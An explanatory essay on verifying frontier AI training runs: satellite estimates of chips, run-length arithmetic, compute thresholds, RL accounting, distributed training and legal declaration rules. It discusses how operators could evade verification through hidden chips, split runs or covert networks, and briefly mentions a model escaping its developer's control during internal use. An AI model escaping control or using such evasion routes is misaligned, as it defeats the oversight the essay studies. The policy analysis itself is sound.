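# Declared training runs and in-progress monitoring as a warning point for AI verification

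## What happens between building a data centre and releasing a model?

AI verification means checking whether the companies and states that build advanced AI systems follow the rules they have accepted. Much of the thinking comes from nuclear arms control, where inspectors compare what a country has declared with what they find on site. Most proposals for AI start with the hardware, because the most capable models are trained in data centres with thousands of specialised chips. Chips in those numbers are hard to hide and have few other uses.

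The operator is the company or state that controls the chips and runs the training. The verifier is the outside party, perhaps a regulator or a foreign government, that independently checks the operator's activities. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early and detailed proposal, assumes that the operator may gain from breaking a rule but will break it only if it can still look compliant. This excludes a state that openly withdraws from an agreement, since there would be nothing left to detect.

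The tools for this work are mostly unfinished. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are also hopeful, but warn that many of the necessary technologies do not exist yet or have never been tested against someone determined to cheat.

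A verifier that fears a dangerous project could act while the data centre is being built, while the model is in training, or once the finished model's capabilities are evident. Waiting gives the verifier better evidence but less room to act. Is the "middle stage", from the declaration or start of a training run to the end of training, the best time for a verifier to look closer or step in? A declaration is the operator's statement of what its chips are doing or will do.

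### Chips and buildings

An operator could realistically clear a field and switch on 100,000 AI chips there twenty months later. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers*, a tracking page from the nonprofit research group Epoch AI. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives a range of just over one year to about 3.6 years.

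Outsiders can estimate how many chips a data centre holds. Chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside the building, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts at Epoch AI count the cooling units and the fans on each, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate the computers' electrical power and then the number of chips. Permits for backup generators provide a second estimate. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the error at a factor of 1.4 or less in four cases out of five. Some errors are larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one type of cooling unit for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

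Such estimates can also come very early. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, a September 2026 page, projects capacity for the end of 2028 at a site still under construction. But as of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered only 46% of the world's working AI computing capacity, with a plausible range from 30% to 79%. Company statements do not reliably fill the gap. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found in two case studies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, that commercial announcements did not match what the images showed.

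The verifier still can't tell from any of this what the chips are for. For Google's data centre in Omaha, for example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates the equivalent of 199,000 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, and 237 megawatts of power for the computers, but it lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)". Knowing the user would not be enough either, because the same chips do several kinds of work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, sort that work into research and development (which includes training), answering customers, answering the company's own staff and systems, and monitoring for misuse. Even if the verifier knew that the imagined site was for training, it could not tell from the hardware what the model was meant to do. According to Shavit, training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and the two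 differ at most in code and data.

The data centre is evidence of capacity. It limits what the operator could do there, and the verifier knows where it is.

### Pretraining

In month 21 the operator starts training a model, which is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training means adjusting the parameters until the model does its task well. A training run is one continuous stretch of training on a set of chips, from the first parameter update to the last. Large runs take weeks or months.

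The first phase is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of text or other data. One chip would take far too long, so the operator divides the work among thousands of them. Each chip handles a share of the data or a part of the model, and the chips exchange results over very fast links. They then use these results to adjust the model's parameters slightly, and the cycle repeats. Each cycle is called an iteration, and a large run has thousands or even millions of them.

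From time to time the operator saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state. If hardware fails, training can resume from the last checkpoint and little work is lost. Checkpoints are also useful to a verifier because they provide a record of the training run. Shavit's monitoring framework relies on them, and so does re-execution, which means rerunning a sample of the declared work to check whether it gives the declared result.

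A training run's size is usually measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in the run. An H100 chip can perform at most about 2 × 10^15 FLOP a second at the precision that most large training runs use. Suppose the imagined site has 100,000 of these chips and gets 40% of that peak in practice. The site then performs about 7 × 10^24 FLOP a day and passes 10^26 in about two weeks. If pretraining lasts three months, the total is roughly 6 × 10^26.

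That sum matters because many proposed rules rest on a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which the operator must report a run, submit it to checks or not carry it out. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so a threshold is meant to pick out the runs that deserve attention and spare the rest. Recent disclosures have weakened that reasoning. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year had each taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many had taken much less. These included models that advanced the state of the art, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the figure includes the later phases of training and called it bad news for agreements that depend on watching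 large clusters. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Even so, a threshold at that level would have missed most of the models that one leading developer released that year.

During pretraining the operator also tracks the pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each small piece of text that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. A model that always gives the right piece a one-in-four chance has a loss of 1.39, and a better model that always gives it a one-in-two chance has a lower loss of 0.69. The loss is also called log-perplexity. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that developers should compare their models by this measure and base shared safety standards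 on it.

During training, an outsider without access to the site can see hardly more than before. With a declaration, on-site power meters or access to checkpoints, a verifier can learn that the operator is using these chips to make a large new model, something satellite images could not show. This is evidence of purpose, but even the operator does not yet know what the model will be able to do, because a loss figure does not show which abilities it has. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying of OpenAI's published curve that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

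### Reinforcement learning

By month 24 the imagined model predicts text very well but is not yet very useful. In the next phase, reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, and the training process adjusts it according to how well it did. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists abilities that models learn in this phase, including solving science problems, writing code and behaving as helpful and harmless assistants. Pretraining loss does not measure any of these abilities.

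The omission is serious. On OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5.2 scored hardly better on pretraining loss than GPT-4, which is nearly three years older. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the later phases of training, though the test text was small and at least one critic suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. If he is right, a verifier who stopped monitoring after pretraining would have missed most of what made those models better. The middle stage therefore has to include RL. OpenAI now treats RL as a risk in its own right. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any RL run at the frontier, meaning among the most capable models.

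### Testing, internal use and release

Training ends in month 26, and the operator spends a month testing the model. The tests give the first direct evidence that a model is dangerous, rather than just large. In August 2026, for instance, OpenAI voluntarily published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which disclosed early signs that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's own risk framework.

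In month 27, four months before any customer has access, the operator's staff begin to use the model, a stage that outsiders easily overlook. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this internal deployment as a separate phase between research and external deployment. Three Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026 were still unreleased in early December, 凤凰网 reported, and the November model was well ahead of the best one the company sold. An earlier unreleased Anthropic model scored 62.8% on a test of how far it could stand in for the company's own researchers, against 54.8% for the next best model, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Harm from a model that speeds up AI development or escapes its developer's control can start at this stage, even if the model is never released.

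What outsiders can see at this stage depends almost entirely on what the operator is willing to show them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states, "Today, the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs." Even outsiders who are given access have trouble sharing what they learn. The evaluation group METR had unusually deep access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

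In month 31 the operator releases the model, and anyone can test it. The evidence is strongest at this point, but there may be little left to stop. Shavit notes that anyone with a copy of the parameters can copy them again without detection and run the model on consumer hardware.

### Being early and being right

Warning time is the time between a usable signal and the event it warns of. If the event is the start of internal use, in month 27, the cleared field gives 27 months of warning, the start of pretraining gives six, and test results give a few weeks at best. The public release comes four months after internal use starts, too late to serve as a warning.

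Two further numbers describe how reliable a signal is. The detection rate is the share of real cases that a test flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Even if a test does well on both, many of its alarms can be false when real cases are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 data centres host a forbidden run, and a test has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. It flags nine of the ten sites with a forbidden run and nine of the other ninety, so half of its alarms are false.

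A method can be excellent at detecting large training runs and still be nearly useless for predicting whether the resulting model will be dangerous. Even with a perfect count of the FLOP at the imagined site, the verifier would not know whether the model can design a pathogen or only write good marketing copy. Baker and colleagues likewise separate proving that a model took fewer than a given number of operations from showing that such a limit addresses the real concern, which they write needs its own analysis.

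How much accuracy a verifier needs depends on what it means to do next, and there are broadly three options.

- **Asking** means requesting an explanation from the operator, for example of an odd gap in its records.
- **Inspecting** means examining the site, the staff, the records or the model more closely than routine checks allow.
- **Halting** means making the operator stop the run, or switch off some or all of its chips, while the verifier investigates or for good.

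Baker and colleagues arrange similar steps in order of escalation for cases where the evidence is ambiguous, with a precautionary shutdown among the last because of its economic cost. At the rate in Epoch AI's cost model, about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, switching off the imagined site would idle about $4.5 billion worth of buildings and equipment. Because a letter costs almost nothing, a verifier can send one based on a test that is wrong half the time, but it could hardly order a shutdown on that evidence. The proof needed for a halt also depends on the agreement's rule. If the agreement forbids all runs above a certain size, proof that such a run is under way is enough. If it forbids only dangerous models, the verifier also has to show that the model being trained is likely to become dangerous, which even the operator may not know in month 22.

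## How long does a run last, and is there always a single run to watch?

A verifier can halt a training run only before it finishes. Pretraining at the imagined site takes three months, and the verifier will use part of that time to notice the run, check it and decide what to do. An operator with ten times as many chips could finish the same run in just over a week.

### Calculating the length

The length of a run is the amount of work divided by the speed of the chips:

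run length = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × share of peak achieved)

The last term is there because no operator gets the full peak speed. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, and some break down.

Take a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and suppose the operator achieves 40% of that peak. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second, so they need 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A million such chips need about 3 days, and 10,000 need about 290. Other totals scale in the same way:

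| Total compute | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^26 FLOP | 290 days | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 290 days | 29 days |

Peak speed depends on how many bits the chips use to store each number. An H100 reaches about 10^15 FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers. The imagined site works at the faster rate, so it passes 10^26 FLOP in two weeks instead of four. The difference can be larger on newer chips. In the LessWrong thread that backslashN started, the user Vladimir Nesov puts it at a factor of 4.4 for Nvidia's Rubin chips. A verifier that has counted the chips correctly but doesn't know the number format can therefore misjudge the run's length by a factor of two or more.

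The number of chips may also change during a run. Epoch AI thinks an operator could, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips to a run in progress. A run of 10^26 FLOP that starts on 50,000 chips would take 58 days if the number of chips stayed the same. If the operator doubles the number on day 20, the run ends on day 39, and the verifier has 19 days left instead of the 38 it expected.

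### What remains after the delays

If the goal is to stop a run before it finishes, the usable warning time is the run length minus the time needed to detect the run, check what it is, and decide on a response. Suppose these steps take seven, ten and five days. In the 29-day run, the verifier is ready to act on day 22, with a week left, but the operator has already done three quarters of the computing. If the same run used 10,000 chips, the verifier would still have almost nine months. With a million chips, the run would end 19 days before the decision.

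Faster chips shorten a training run but not the delays in verification, which depend on inspectors, laboratories and committees. A verifier that needs three weeks to reach a decision cannot do so before a three-day run ends, however good its instruments are, unless it learned of the run before training began.

A verifier that misses the end of a run may still catch the model before its release. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and the public announcement. That interval helps if the concern is public release, but much less if the danger starts when the operator's own staff begin to use the model.

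### Measured run lengths

The largest runs with published figures have mostly taken about three months. The table below uses data from Epoch AI for every column except the last. That column applies the formula in reverse to find how many H100s would have done the same work in the same time, running at 40% of a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second. The developers used several kinds of chip.

| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Days | Equivalent H100s |
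|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 15 | 600 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 64 | 1,100 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 95 | 6,400 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 100 | 14,000 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 89 | 12,000 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 90 | 110,000 |

Runs became much longer between GPT-3 and GPT-4, but seem to have stopped lengthening since, at least among these models. Grok 3 used about 17 times as much compute as GPT-4, but its run was five days shorter because its developer, xAI, used more and faster chips. Some runs were much shorter or longer than most. ByteDance trained a model in 21 days in early 2024, and Falcon-180B, from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, took 180 days in 2023. The data include no models from 2026, so the three-month figure may be out of date for the newest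 ones.

The trend in run length is upward when fitted over longer periods. Among notable models of all kinds, run length has grown by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010. In a sample of 38 language models that were among the five largest when they came out, Epoch AI finds that it has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020.

Run lengths should stop growing at about nine months, because an operator that starts a run commits itself to the methods and chips of that day, and both improve quickly. Suppose the operator wants the best possible model on a fixed date, and progress makes each dollar of computing g times as effective every year. A run of L years has to start L years before that date, so its effective compute is proportional to L ÷ g^L, which is greatest when L = 1 ÷ ln g. Epoch AI's median estimates are a threefold gain a year from algorithms and a 1.35-fold gain from hardware prices,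 so g is 4.05 and the best L is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which matches Epoch AI's own median. If past trends continue, frontier runs would reach this limit around May 2027, with a plausible range of August 2025 to September 2029.

The same formula gives a reason to expect shorter runs. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length falls to 5.7 months. A run keeps the method it started with, and that method becomes outdated sooner when research moves faster.

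The lengths of record-breaking runs are a misleading guide for a verifier that enforces a fixed compute threshold, though, because a run of fixed size gets shorter as data centres grow. Record-breaking runs have stayed long because developers keep making them bigger. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since xAI's Colossus 1 opened in August 2024. If that continues, a run that takes 29 days at the record site today will take about 15 days at the record site seven months from now, and about a week at the record site fourteen months from now.

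### Building takes longer than training

Data centres still take far longer to build than models take to train. Even the last stage of construction can take longer than a training run. GPT-4's whole run took less than 150 days, which is the time Epoch AI assumes by default between the completion of a data centre's roof and its first operation when it dates a site from satellite images. During that time, workers fit out the interior and install the racks and the network.

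It is hard to tell whether data centres are being built faster. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimated one to two years for a $3 billion data centre and two to three years for a very large one, at $10 billion to $30 billion. The largest sites now take less than two years, so some builders are beating that estimate even as the sites grow. Elsewhere, the electricity supply causes delays. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the shell of a building in most American markets, but an average wait of four years for power.

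The fastest well-known case is Colossus, which xAI says it fitted into a former Electrolux factory in Memphis in 122 days, a figure the investment firm BOND repeats. An operator that starts with an existing building can thus reduce the warning that construction gives to about four months. An operator that rents chips in someone else's data centre gives no such warning, and Epoch AI puts the lead time for rentals under $30 million at about zero. In those cases, the run itself is the first thing a verifier could notice.

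### Strong models from smaller runs

The arithmetic so far depends on there being one large run that stands out from everything else the operator does. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP casts doubt on that assumption.

Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, says that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do, so a run's total compute has become a poor guide to the model's abilities. According to 凤凰网, he adds that a developer might stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. But much of it goes into experiments, RL and synthetic data (training material produced by models).

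California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to identify frontier models. Any run below that threshold would take less than 29 days on the 100,000 chips of the first example, so a verifier would have less time to monitor the runs that the threshold does not require anyone to report.

The largest runs are still above the threshold. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, is the largest run known to Epoch AI, and Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26. He also thinks that newer methods get about three times as much out of each FLOP, so a developer using them would need only about 10^26 to match Fable 5, and more to match its successors. These are an outsider's guesses, but they suggest that the threshold is now roughly where the strongest models of mid-2026 would fall, and that it will soon be too high to catch them.

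The shift also affects plans for an international slowdown. *backslashN* points to Plan A, which proposes that developers publish their algorithmic advances, on the assumption that verifiers would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. If smaller clusters are enough, that assumption fails sooner. Another user in the thread concludes that covert projects would be easier than Plan A assumes and that a pause could not last as long.

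One reply is to lower the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the same figure as in the European Union's AI Act. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the cost would fall on smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an advantage, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. He puts the leading models near 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. His estimate may be fair for the biggest runs, but it is more than ten times the compute used to train most of the 2026 Claude models.

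Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would help a verifier with large runs. If the verifier starts watching a run when it crosses the threshold, it would notice a 10^26 FLOP run on 100,000 chips on day 3, with 26 days to go, instead of on the last day. The gain is small for runs that only just exceed 10^25 FLOP, because they finish in three days on the same chips. The verifier would also have many more runs to check. The benefit would be temporary if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, because a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25 in about two years.

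### Reinforcement learning looks like ordinary use

Even a well-placed threshold requires agreement on which computing counts as training. This is fairly easy for pretraining, where nearly all of the computing goes into adjusting the parameters. It is harder for RL, because before each adjustment the model has to write many attempts at its tasks, and a program or another model has to score them.

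*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that most of RL consists of producing and scoring the model's attempts. While the model writes these attempts, the chips are doing inference, the same work they do when a customer asks a question. Only the step that adjusts the model is specific to training. An observer who sees thousands of chips generating text therefore cannot easily tell whether the text is for customers or for the next update.

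The FLOP count for an RL phase depends on whether it includes the model's attempts or only the parameter updates. If the attempts take 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the updates take 2 × 10^25, an operator that counts both reports 10^26, and one that counts only the updates reports a fifth of that. Both could claim to be honest unless the rule specifies what to count. Anthropic's figure of less than 10^26 includes RL, but a verifier comparing several companies would have to make sure they all count the same way.

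A run's start date can also be unclear. An operator could let its engineers use a model for months, record which of the model's code worked, and then train on those records. The chips would have produced that code while serving staff, before it became training data, so it would be difficult to say on which day training began.

The border between pretraining and RL also isn't fixed. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan warns that if a rule capped only pretraining, developers would turn to smaller base models with very intensive RL, and might move some ordinary text prediction into the RL phase. Anthropic already has thousands of RL environments, which are sets of tasks with a way of scoring them.

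One answer is to track what all of a company's chips are doing instead of which computing belongs to a run. Anthropic proposes that developers report how they allocate their compute, how much of their AI research is done by AI systems, and how well people oversee AI agents. It plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and follow these figures. A breakdown of compute use would show a shift from serving customers to RL even if no one could name the day a run started. But the categories would still depend on the company's records, and the verifier couldn't tell from company-wide totals which model to examine.

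### Repeated updates to an existing model

A new product name may not mean a new pretraining run. Anthropic released Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet between June 2024 and February 2025, and all three have the same pretraining loss on the company's published curve. Mythos Preview and Fable 5, from April and June 2026, also have the same loss as each other. Equal losses suggest, but do not prove, that the company pretrained one model for each group and then trained it further in different ways.

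Developers can also resume pretraining a finished model, using more or better text and perhaps a larger cluster. Nesov reads the published loss curves as a sign that OpenAI and Anthropic both do this.

A run then becomes hard to define. If it lasts from the first parameter update to the last, a model that its developer keeps improving may be in the same run for years. If every round of updates is a new run, most runs are small and short. For example, a developer might train a model with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and then update it three times, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP each time. Each update would take about six days on 100,000 chips, and no single step would reach the 10^26 threshold. But the finished model would have taken 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in total, passing the threshold halfway through the second update.

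Counting a model's compute cumulatively across updates closes much of this gap. SB 53's 10^26-operation threshold includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. To apply such a rule, a verifier would need reliable records of which earlier models a model was built from, since the last update looks small on its own.

Even with complete records, it is sometimes unclear which compute to count. Developers often use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. Nesov suspects that Anthropic made one of its Opus models partly this way. Leaving the larger model's compute out of the smaller model's total understates the effort behind the smaller model's abilities, but including all of it would make every small model distilled from a large one count as large, including many that pose no danger.

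Developers still do large, distinct training runs. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, 凤凰网 reports. A company can announce such a delay only if the run has a planned start. Nesov guesses that the run will use 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take a million chips of the kind in the first example about 43 days. A verifier can therefore still expect a recognisable event when a developer moves to a bigger base model, but not before every significant gain in ability. In the months between large runs, the updates may give it only days of warning.

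### Training spread over several sites

An operator can also split one run among several data centres. Connections between distant sites are slower than those within a site, so each site can train its own copy of the model on its own share of the data for a while before the sites combine their results. Epoch AI expects that developers may spread training over more clusters once extending runs is no longer worthwhile.

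The formula for run length still works if the verifier counts the chips at all the sites. Five sites with 20,000 chips each would complete 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, provided they lost no speed by being apart. Each site would have done only 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the operator declares all five, the verifier's extra work is mostly adding up the figures and perhaps dealing with several governments. A halt would have to reach every site, because the others could continue if only one stopped.

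A secret network of many small sites is a harder case. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superhuman AI, has proposed an agreement under which states would register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the first version of the proposal left a gap, because someone might collect chips in secret, keep each group below the limit, and train a model over ordinary internet connections. The author built a simulator to estimate how well this would work, and MIRI then added a memory limit alongside the computing limit. MIRI estimates that this change nearly doubles the cost of such an operation and requires five times as many sites.

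MIRI's main argument is that a covert network for training a frontier-scale model would be very unlikely to stay hidden. It would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. Under the agreement, states would first locate and track most existing chips, which would leave few for a secret project. Whistleblowers would be legally protected and rewarded. The United States and China could demand inspections of suspicious places, and evidence at one site might lead inspectors to the rest.

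That conclusion is plausible for an operation of the size MIRI has in mind, but weaker for a smaller one. The simulator extrapolates from published experiments to scales no one has tried, and MIRI published its summary in April 2026, eight months before Anthropic revealed how little compute most of its models had needed. If a dangerous model takes fewer FLOP than MIRI assumed, the network can be smaller and fewer people have to keep the secret. The argument also depends on states having found most of the chips, but Epoch AI's public database covered less than half of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2026. Governments with access to sales and customs records could find more, but they would have to do so before the agreement took effect.

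Unlike a threshold for runs, MIRI's registration rule applies to chips and memory regardless of how their owner uses them. This is an advantage because a verifier can start monitoring a cluster without first establishing that a training run exists.

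## What does declaring a run tell a verifier, and when must it be done?

Under a registration rule, the verifier knows where the chips are but not what they are being used for. The simplest way to find out is to require the operator to declare its training runs. A declaration takes little effort and can reach the verifier before the first parameter update, when there is no run yet to measure. But the verifier has only the operator's word that the declaration is true. Laws on frontier AI also differ widely in how much they require operators to disclose and how early.

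### What a useful declaration contains

Suppose the operator of the imagined site has to file a declaration before it starts pretraining. A useful one might look like this, with invented entries:

| Item | Example entry | Use to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The company, and any customer it trains for | Someone to hold responsible |
| Site | Address and building | A place to inspect |
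| Chips | 100,000 H100s, using 8-bit numbers | An upper limit on speed |
| Planned compute | 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP | Comparison with the threshold |
| Dates | March 1 to May 31 | The time left to act |
| Type of work | Pretraining a new text model, with RL from June | The pattern of computing to expect |
| Checkpoints | One every 12 hours, kept for two years | A list of saved copies to ask for |
| Changes | Notice within two days if chips, compute or end date change by more than 10% | A declaration that stays true |

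The entries constrain one another. At 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s perform about 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP in the 92 days from March 1 to May 31. An operator that hid half of its chips by declaring only 50,000 would also have to declare half the compute, a run twice as long, or chips working at an implausible 80% of their peak. Each of these would be another false entry that a verifier could detect with a power meter or a checkpoint.

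The duty to report changes matters because an honest declaration can go out of date in a few weeks, for example when the operator adds chips and the run ends early.

### Why it helps even if the operator may lie

Imagine two data centres with identical cooling equipment and grid connections, and 100,000 chips each. The northern site's operator has declared the run in the table, while the southern site's operator has declared only work for customers and no training. In April, power meters at both sites record a pattern typical of training.

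Without declarations, the verifier would have two identical readings and no reason to worry about one more than the other. Many companies train large models legally, so it would have to find out what each model was for, which the hardware cannot show. With declarations, the verifier expects the northern reading and only has to check whether the run is as large as the operator stated. The southern reading contradicts what the operator declared. If the agreement requires operators to declare every run above a certain size, the verifier needs to show only that an undeclared run above that size is under way, because failing to declare it breaks the rule even if the model is harmless.

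Declarations also make an imperfect test more useful. Suppose that 50 of 100 sites are training large models, ten of them in secret, and that a test for training has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Applied to all the sites, the test flags 45 of the 50 that are training and five of the 50 that are not. Only nine of those 50 alarms come from secret runs. If the other 40 operators have declared their runs, the verifier can check those sites another way and apply the test only to the remaining 60. It then produces 14 alarms, nine of them from secret runs. The share of alarms that come from secret runs rises from 18% to 64%, even though the test is the same.

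An operator that wants to look compliant, as Shavit assumes, has no easy way to carry out a forbidden run. If it declares the run, it risks refusal. If it declares a smaller or different run, it has to keep that false account consistent for months. If it declares nothing, any good evidence of training is enough to show that it broke the rules.

The scheme has two limits. First, a declaration can state a run's size accurately and still hide the run's purpose. If the northern operator were training a model to break into computer networks, "a new text model" would still be a true description. Second, the scheme works only if the verifier knows about every site. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, distinguishes checking that the visible compute does what the company claims from checking that no other compute exists. He points out that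 even a rule requiring approval before each training run depends on the second check, because a company could do a forbidden run on chips that nobody is watching.

### How early the law requires notice

Few governments have ever required companies to report a training run as such. The table covers the main American and European rules.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | When the authority learns of a run |
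|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 operations | Before or during training |
| US reporting rule proposed under the order | Never took effect | 10^26 operations | Usually three to six months before training, but sometimes after it |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | In force | 10^25 FLOP | Before training or in its first two weeks, if the developer foresees crossing the threshold |
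| California's SB 53 | In force | 10^26 operations | No notice of training; a public report by the time of release |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | 10^26 operations | No notice of training |

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make companies report any ongoing or planned training of powerful models, how they protected the parameters from theft, and how the models did in safety tests. The department sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Under that rule, a company would have had to email the department every quarter about any run above 10^26 operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct in the next six months. It would also have had to report any cluster with a peak above 10^20 operations a second, roughly the peak of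 50,000 H100s working with 8-bit numbers and half the capacity of the imagined site.

The notices would have given ample warning of runs planned well in advance. The notice due on April 15 covered plans up to October 15, so a company that planned six months ahead would have disclosed a run three to six months before it began. But a run planned at short notice could have ended before it was reported. If a company decided on April 20 to start a 29-day run on May 1, its next notice would have been due on July 15, more than six weeks after the run ended. The company would then have had another 30 days to answer the department's questions.

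Later laws could copy the proposal's requirement that a company that had reported a run, and then had nothing new to report, affirm that in each of the next seven quarters. An affirmation of no activity is a declaration, like the southern operator's, and evidence of training can prove it false, whereas an operator that stays silent has made no claim to disprove. The proposal was never tested, because President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the rule.

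Of the three remaining laws, the European Union's AI Act now requires notification the earliest. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10^25 FLOP or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that developers have to reserve chips before a large pretraining run, so the Commission expects them to estimate the model's total compute before the run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin. If it is below, the developer has to keep tracking its compute and notify the Commission if the forecast rises above the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

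The two-week notice period can cover most of a training run. The imagined site passes 10^25 FLOP in about 35 hours. If its operator makes the estimate on the day training starts and takes the full two weeks to notify the Commission, the site will already have done nearly 10^26 FLOP by then. A three-month run would still have eleven weeks left. A run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the threshold, would have finished eleven days before the notice was due.

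Under the guidelines, the notice also contains little more than the compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the developer estimated it. The site, the number of chips and the dates are not among the listed contents, so a verifier could not use the notice to decide which building to visit. The Commission does have a separate power to request information.

A developer can include much more information if it wants to argue that its model poses no systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. The Commission then expects actual or forecast test results and strongly advises adding details such as the number of parameters and the training methods. The developer's legal duties continue while the Commission considers this argument. The incentive is odd because the Commission learns most about the models whose developers are seeking an exemption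 from the rules.

Article 52 also has a gap around internal use. The duty to notify falls on "providers", which the Act defines as those who develop a model and place it on the market. The Commission expects notice from companies training a model they intend to sell in Europe. A company that trained a model only to speed up its own research could argue that it owed no notice.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum is €1.5 billion. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which a company could treat as a small addition to the cost of a large run.

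SB 53 applies to a developer as soon as it starts training a model that it intends to take past 10^26 operations, but it does not require the developer to tell the state that the run has started. The developer must publish a report on the model by the day it releases the model. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. These summaries could give California some warning between the end of training and release, but too late to stop the run. The RAISE Act follows a similar approach and requires large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Such a report could arrive during training if something went wrong, but a run without incidents would not trigger one.

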